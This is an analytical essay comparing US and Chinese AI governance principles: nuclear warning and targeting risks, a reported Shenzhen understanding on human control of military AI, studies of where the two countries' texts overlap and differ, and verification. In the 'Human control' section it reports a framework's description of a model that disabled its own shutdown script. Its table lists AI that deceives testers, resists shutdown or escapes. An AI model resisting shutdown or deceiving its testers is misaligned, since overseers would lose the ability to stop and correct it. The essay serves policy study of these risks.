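Even a very good warning system could mislead a president. Suppose it never misses an attack and raises a false alarm only once in ten years, while the true chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so any given alarm would be about 99% likely to be false. A president who had heard only that the system never misses might believe the alarm was almost certainly real. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. The Lima sentence does not require either country to keep someone in Petrov's position.

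This gap may grow. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward a posture that would let it launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the missiles land. Leaders with less time to decide will depend more on whatever produces the warning.

#### Targeting advice

A model could also recommend targets and weapons, or predict how the enemy would respond. If it gives a president three options and all of them involve a nuclear strike, the president still makes the decision, but without a non-nuclear option, which might have been the most important one. Military staff have always shaped presidents' options too, but a president can ask a general why an option is missing and has some basis for judging the answer.

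#### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

An autonomous drone carrying ordinary explosives could find and destroy a nuclear missile launcher without anyone having decided to use a nuclear weapon. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American drone hunting conventional launchers could hit nuclear ones by mistake. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them, and consider using their remaining missiles before they lost those too. The Lima sentence would require a person to make that decision, but would not restrict the drone attack that led to it.

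### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding could fill part of this last gap, depending on which version of it is right. Bessent described it on CNBC on November 20, 2026, the day after the presidents met. AsiaOne quotes him describing its scope in two ways in one sentence, saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

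"Any military decisions" would cover the ship's gun, the drone hunting tanks and probably software that schedules fuel deliveries. It would require a person to take part each time the gun fired, which would defeat the gun's purpose. "Major military actions", which is far narrower, would surely cover a nuclear launch or the opening strike of a war, but possibly not one drone attacking one tank. Later in the interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which suggests that the narrower version is closer to what he meant. Under that version, one officer could approve an operation and autonomous weapons could then choose thousands of targets over the next few days.

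"Involved" is also weaker than the words both governments had used before. The Pentagon's directive uses "judgment", and the Lima sentence uses "control". An officer who receives a copy of a machine's decision is in a sense involved in it, even if the officer doesn't judge or control anything.

No published text settles these questions. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua, but the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed Bessent's version by early December. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

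Bessent probably didn't invent the understanding, since Beijing could easily have embarrassed him by denying it. But he may have turned a general remark into a specific one. If Xi repeated his usual statement about human control and Trump agreed, an American official could fairly conclude that the statement covered weapons, while a Chinese official could say that Xi had promised nothing new. Treasury secretaries also rarely announce limits on military operations.

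### Could either side check?

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count because they are large and hard to hide. Autonomy is mostly software, and the same drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack by itself in another. An inspector who examined the drone couldn't know which mode it would use later. Wreckage from a strike would not normally show whether a person had approved the target.

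Nuclear command systems are even harder to inspect. Neither government would let the other study how a launch order travels from the leader to a missile crew, because that knowledge would help an enemy block the order.

Arms control researchers have proposed sealed records as a partial solution for conventional weapons. A weapon would record each attack along with the operator's approval. The military would compute a short code, called a hash, from each record and give only the code to the other side or to a neutral body. The code reveals nothing useful about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If a strike became controversial, investigators could ask for the record and check whether anyone had altered it.

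This could expose records that someone had changed afterwards, but a government could still leave an attack out of the system or enter a false approval from the start. The records also could not show how much thought went into an approval. An officer who has to approve 400 targets in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. All 400 approvals would be genuine even if the officer had done little more than agree with the machine.

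The Lima sentence on nuclear launch can't be verified, but it is fairly believable because neither side would gain much by breaking it. Both presidents want to keep the launch decision for themselves, and a machine that launched by mistake could lead to the destruction of the country that built it. For the same reason, the sentence probably changed little. It would matter more if one government came to fear a surprise attack that would kill its leaders, because a system that retaliated automatically would then look more attractive. Officials who oppose such a system can cite the sentence.

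Countries have much more to gain by breaking a promise of human control over conventional weapons than over nuclear launch. A drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a drone that depends on a radio link may be useless once the enemy jams the signal. The promise could hold in peacetime and collapse in the first week of a war, with each army claiming that the other broke it first.

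Even so, such a promise can affect what militaries build before a war. Engineers could include a reliable way to recall a drone, and lawyers could object to a drone that had none. The Pentagon's directive already provides a process in which those objections count, unless the review is waived. The Shenzhen understanding could have a similar effect in China only if Chinese officers knew it existed. The two governments could publish one agreed sentence when the presidents meet in Miami in mid-December, which would at least give the understanding the same standing as the Lima sentence.

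## How far the two sets of principles overlap

Promises about weapons are a small part of what the two governments have written about AI. Several groups of researchers have compared these writings more broadly, and what they found depends partly on what they were looking for. Those seeking common ground found a good deal of it, but studies meant to explain the differences also found many.

### The search for common ground

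The most systematic comparison is *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025). It compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages and grades the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. It treats the risks the documents describe separately from the ways of governing those risks.

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the value of involving many groups in governance, all of which few governments would oppose. The sample also mixes official and corporate texts, and one important difference was between companies. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, American laboratories defined "dangerous capabilities" and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted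 it systematically.

Siddiqui and colleagues chose topics from the overlaps for future talks, leaving out anything too sensitive. They suggested that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies could work on reliability and adversarial testing, and companies could work on marking where content came from. Experts could discuss newer ideas in unofficial talks.

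Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, studied the narrower question of whether experts and officials in both countries had acknowledged the most extreme dangers. They searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐), and followed a similar procedure for American statements. They found that people in both countries had warned of AI that escapes human control and of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

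Wasil and Durgin say that their search was not systematic. They also looked only for statements that acknowledged the risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were. Few of the examples are official positions. Of the seven Chinese examples they print on safety and security, four come from scholars and three from one TC260 document on generative AI. Only one of those three warns about models that deceive people or copy themselves, and the other two are about forbidden content. Of the five American examples, three come from members of Congress, two come from expert witnesses, and none comes from the president or a federal agency.

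### The search for differences

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, by Guest and Wei for the American research organization RAND, reviews the two countries' policies on general-purpose AI and identifies three areas of divergence: the focus of domestic regulation, its key principles, and each country's approach to international governance. These categories are useful because they separate what a government regulates from the reasons it gives, and two governments could both want "safe" AI and still regulate different products. The review did not count words or grade documents.

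In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) used software to find the most distinctive terms in 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years, four Chinese national plans and a set of Chinese local plans. The top 20 lists for the American documents contained 206 different terms, against 53 for the Chinese national plans, and Hine and Floridi concluded that the American focus was broader. But there were four times as many American documents as Chinese national plans, so most of that gap is to be expected. The number of different terms per document is almost the same, at 12.9 for the American documents and 13.25 for the Chinese national plans.

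Their finding on rivalry holds up better. A report by an American national security commission mentioned China 205 times, while only one of the four Chinese national plans mentioned America. Chinese drafters still tend not to name America, as when TC260 complained about chip controls by "certain countries".

Hine and Floridi explain the contrast partly through the Protestant work ethic and Confucian ideas of harmony. This explanation is hard to test. It also doesn't easily account for the two reversals in American policy since 2021, because the Protestant work ethic presumably didn't change that quickly.

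Guo and Zhang make the boldest claim, that the two governments regulate different things under one name. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that the word "safety" triggers different administrative procedures in each country, so coordination would fail even if both sides wanted it. Their word counts are too small to support the argument, and there is at least one clear counterexample: TC260's 2024 description of the danger of AI-assisted weapons follows the wording of Biden's executive order almost phrase by phrase. Guo and Zhang's claim is more persuasive for "harmful content", which means different things in the two countries, than for nerve agents, which mean the same thing in both.

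### Which findings are out of date

Policy since 2025 has made parts of all these studies out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before the Third Plenum and TC260's first framework. They later noted that Trump had rescinded Biden's order, which is a large loss from a sample of only 14 American texts. The overlap on transparency has also shrunk, because the American tests for frontier models are now classified and the framework for using them is unpublished. The gap between laboratories has narrowed a little. Zhang and colleagues cite an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations were converging with American and British ones.

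Wasil and Durgin wrote that China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute, and that the American institute hoped to lead an international network. China has since launched CnAISDA, and the American institute's name no longer includes the word "safety". In 2024, official evidence on loss of control was easier to find in Washington, but by late 2026 the most detailed official account was from China's TC260.

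American priorities did not stabilise, although Hine and Floridi thought that they "seem to be stabilising under Biden". Guest and Wei's three headings have held up better, although Trump has widened the gap between the two countries under the third by refusing to accept global governance.

### Positions in December 2026

The table below applies the five questions from the start to each government's current position. "Agreed" means that both governments ask for roughly the same thing in their own texts. "Words only" means that they use similar language but ask for different things, or ask different people to act.

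| Subject | Government | Protects | From | Who must act | How binding | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: **agreed** | US | The public, critical infrastructure | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Developers and agencies | Voluntary for developers, criminal law for attackers | CAISI and the NSA; courts |
| | China | The public, national security | The same | Developers and operators | Guidance for developers, criminal law for attackers | Regulators; courts |
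| Loss of control: **words only** | US | Command of national security systems | AI that operators cannot steer | Military and intelligence agencies | Binding on those agencies only | The agencies themselves |
| | China | Human authority, including the state's | AI that deceives testers, resists shutdown or escapes | Developers and operators | Mostly guidance | Regulators, who lack a dependable test |
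| Content and values: **opposed** | US | Accurate and neutral answers | Partisan slant | Suppliers of language models to the government | Binding through contracts | The agency that buys the model |
| | China | Political order, social stability | Subversion and other illegal content | Providers of public services, and users | Binding | CAC |
| Open models: **agreed** | US | American influence, developers' freedom | Dependence on foreign models | Developers | Nothing binding on release | The developer |
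| | China | Wide access, Chinese influence | Foreign monopoly; users who remove safeguards | Developers and open-source communities | Guidance on release | The developer; CAC for public services |
| Pre-release testing: **words only** | US | Networks and infrastructure | Advanced hacking ability | Developers that volunteer | Voluntary | NSA |
| | China | Social stability, users' rights | Mostly illegal content and discrimination | Providers of public services | Binding | CAC |
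| World institutions: **opposed** | US | American companies and the American lead | Foreign regulation | Each government at home, with chosen partners | Nonbinding | Each government |
| | China | Equal access and a say for every country | Technological monopoly | All governments, through the UN and WAICO | Mostly nonbinding | No body with power to inspect |

The two countries' agreement on misuse extends to planned joint action. In May 2026 Bessent said that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. Preventing a terrorist from making a pathogen harms neither government's interests. But the commentary overstates the agreement when it lists mass persuasion among four risks that "nobody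 disputes". The Trump administration told NIST to delete references to misinformation, while China has prohibited recommendation algorithms from manipulating opinion since 2022. The two governments would struggle to agree on an example of manipulation, and therefore on a rule against it.

The agreement on open models is the least reassuring in the table, because both countries in effect accept the risk that someone will remove the safeguards. Trump's 2025 Action Plan encourages open models and leaves developers to decide whether to release them. China also encourages them, and its newest framework proposes no restriction on their release. Both countries have mainly strategic reasons, since each wants the rest of the world to build on its own models.

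GCSP's commentary calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement. The two countries agree on the slogan, but their tests could have almost no questions in common. As evidence from China, the commentary cites a framework requiring tests for extreme risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia, a safety consultancy. That framework is one laboratory's own, whereas the Chinese government's compulsory tests are mostly about content.

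This may be the easiest mark to improve, because each government could add questions to existing tests. Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would require American officials to discuss duties for developers, and their current policy is to impose none.

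The US and Chinese positions on world institutions may become less opposed if those institutions matter less. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects American hostility to global governance to increase China's influence in international organizations and possibly weaken the organizations themselves. China would then have prevailed on who should lead these organizations, but the United States would be ignoring them.

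### Human control: the same words in different places

TC260's latest framework describes a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down. Whether an AI agent that does this violates a government's principle of human control depends on where the agent works.

An AI agent that its developers cannot interrupt or block would violate no federal principle on human control if it kept the books for an American retailer, because none of Trump's orders sets one for private companies. If an American intelligence agency used the agent, it would fail the requirement in NSPM-11 that such systems be controllable. In China, the bookkeeping agent would fall short of the May 2026 guidelines, which say developers should be able to interrupt and block an agent. China's published texts on military AI are mainly diplomatic papers, and outsiders have no approval procedure to compare a Chinese military system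 with.

The most detailed American requirements for human control apply to the military and intelligence agencies, while the most detailed published Chinese requirements apply to commercial products. When Xi says that AI must always be under human control, an American official may think first of weapons, and a Chinese regulator of chatbots and booking agents. This may be why the two accounts of Shenzhen differ.

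The Chinese phrase also covers actions that American officials would not usually call control. According to War on the Rocks, TC260's second framework suggests human intervention to reduce bias and filter out inappropriate outputs. On this view, a censor who deletes a chatbot's answer is exercising human control. Analysts disagree about how much of Beijing's concern is about outputs like these and how much is about AI systems that don't follow instructions. The American government does not have to settle that question before agreeing to anything, because it can ask for a narrower promise.

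The two governments could adopt a joint principle that somebody must be able to stop an advanced system and that it must stay stopped. Both already want an operator to be able to stop a system, as reflected in the Pentagon's directive, NSPM-11, the Chinese agent guidelines and TC260's "one-click control". They could share tests for this without agreeing on politics. Each would need to extend the principle to the area where it is weakest, so Washington would have to cover private developers and Beijing would have to publish something about its army.

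The principle of human control protects people from AI systems that disobey. It would not stop a terrorist from misusing a capable model, even one with a perfect off switch, because the terrorist would be the human in control. The agreement on misuse has to cover such cases separately.

### Values: two governments that edit

Both governments also tell developers what a model should and should not say about politics. Chinese officials could fairly answer criticism of their censorship by pointing to Trump's order on "woke AI", in which he calls one set of ideas dogma and tells suppliers to keep it out of their models.

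The two sets of principles are partly alike. Each government presents its preference as something nearly everyone would want, neutrality in the US and social stability in China, and each leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral or stable. Hine and Floridi complained in 2022 that Trump's "American values" were nebulous and that China's "human values" were even less well defined. Both governments have since been more specific about what they want from a chatbot, which makes the opposition between them easier to see.

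The two sets of principles conflict when a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A model supplied to an American agency should answer truthfully and indicate where the evidence is incomplete. A public chatbot in China that gave the same answer would put its provider in serious trouble with the government. No single answer could satisfy both governments, and better translation would not help because they already understand each other's positions.

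Trump's order allows a model to write a one-sided speech in favor of diversity programs if the user asks for one, but the Jamestown Foundation notes that China's Interim Measures apply to users as well as providers. The TC260 document that Wasil and Durgin quote would have providers suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in a day.

The American and Chinese rules are similar in kind but very different in degree, in their penalties as much as in their content. A developer that ignores the American order loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese provider that ignores the content rules can lose its whole domestic business.

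This disagreement could also disrupt talks on safety. War on the Rocks reports that TC260 lists "values alignment" among the fundamentals of trustworthy AI, together with not interfering in a country's political and social system. At Bletchley, both governments had used "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend. A Chinese delegate who proposed joint work on alignment might mean either sense, and an American delegate who accepted without asking which could end up discussing how to filter answers about Taiwan. A better question for both is whether the model follows a legitimate instruction to stop.

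### Are the principles only cheap talk?

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and does not bind the sender. It can still be useful. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other about which side they will take, since neither wants a crash. Two people haggling over a used car have much less reason to believe each other about the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept.

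There is a good deal of evidence that US and Chinese statements on AI commit the two governments to little. Biden's eight principles lasted less than 15 months. Both countries endorsed the first international text on responsible military AI, and neither signed the third. The Lima sentence on nuclear launch appears only in two separate accounts of a meeting, and Bessent's Shenzhen understanding appears in only one. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trade Representative Greer said after the September summit that there were "no specific new AI developments". At about the same time, however, both governments published their agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. At a Brookings event four days after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), experts were due to discuss how the two countries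 were moving forward with both.

Governments within a country can also repeat principles without much commitment to them. Hine and Floridi compared Chinese local AI plans with a 2017 national action plan and found 418 matching passages. A match needed only four characters, so many were stock phrases, but Shenzhen and the Nansha district of Guangzhou had both copied an entire section on health care. Hine and Floridi wondered whether some local governments were only displaying loyalty.

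However, each government has adopted rules that cost its own companies money, without waiting for the other. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) counts three binding measures at the core of China's system: the Interim Measures; the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require companies to file their algorithms with the CAC; and the 2023 rules on synthetic media, which require real-name verification and labels. The paper found no binding federal AI legislation in the United States as of early 2026. But the US government has directives for its military, a memorandum for its intelligence agencies, and export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market.

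Even if all of this is true, the principles may have had no effect. If each government adopts rules for its own reasons, it might have adopted the same ones without ever publishing a principle. The American record supports this view. The administration's stated principles were mostly about speed, and an observer who had studied only those would not have predicted its restrictions on Anthropic.

The Chinese record gives the skeptic less support. The line about keeping AI under human control appeared in an expert committee's list in 2021 and is now in TC260's latest framework, and the agent guidelines now call for developers to provide practical ways to interrupt a system. These changes took five years, and most of the result is still guidance. But officials could cite the earlier wording at each step, which made the next step easier to defend. The government also produced ethical norms roughly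 on the schedule in the State Council's 2017 plan.

Joint statements need separate treatment, because the two countries' interests align on some issues and conflict on others. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He is right about nuclear launches, where both presidents want the same thing, and about keeping instructions for making weapons from terrorists. He is probably wrong about battlefield drones. Promises about equal access to technology are closer to bargaining between parties with conflicting interests.

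The principles each government enforces most strongly are mostly ones the other doesn't share. China enforces its content rules and the United States its export controls, while the principles they share, especially on loss of control, rest largely on guidance and voluntary agreements. This doesn't prove that either government is insincere about the shared principles. Content rules protect the Party now, and chip controls protect an American lead now, whereas a rule against loss of control would impose burdens now to prevent something that might happen later.

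Convincing evidence would be a case where a government applies a shared principle even though doing so hurts a company it likes. The restrictions on Anthropic don't quite qualify, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Much stronger evidence would be Washington delaying a model from a developer on good terms with the president, or Beijing holding back an open model as popular as Kimi K3 because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities.
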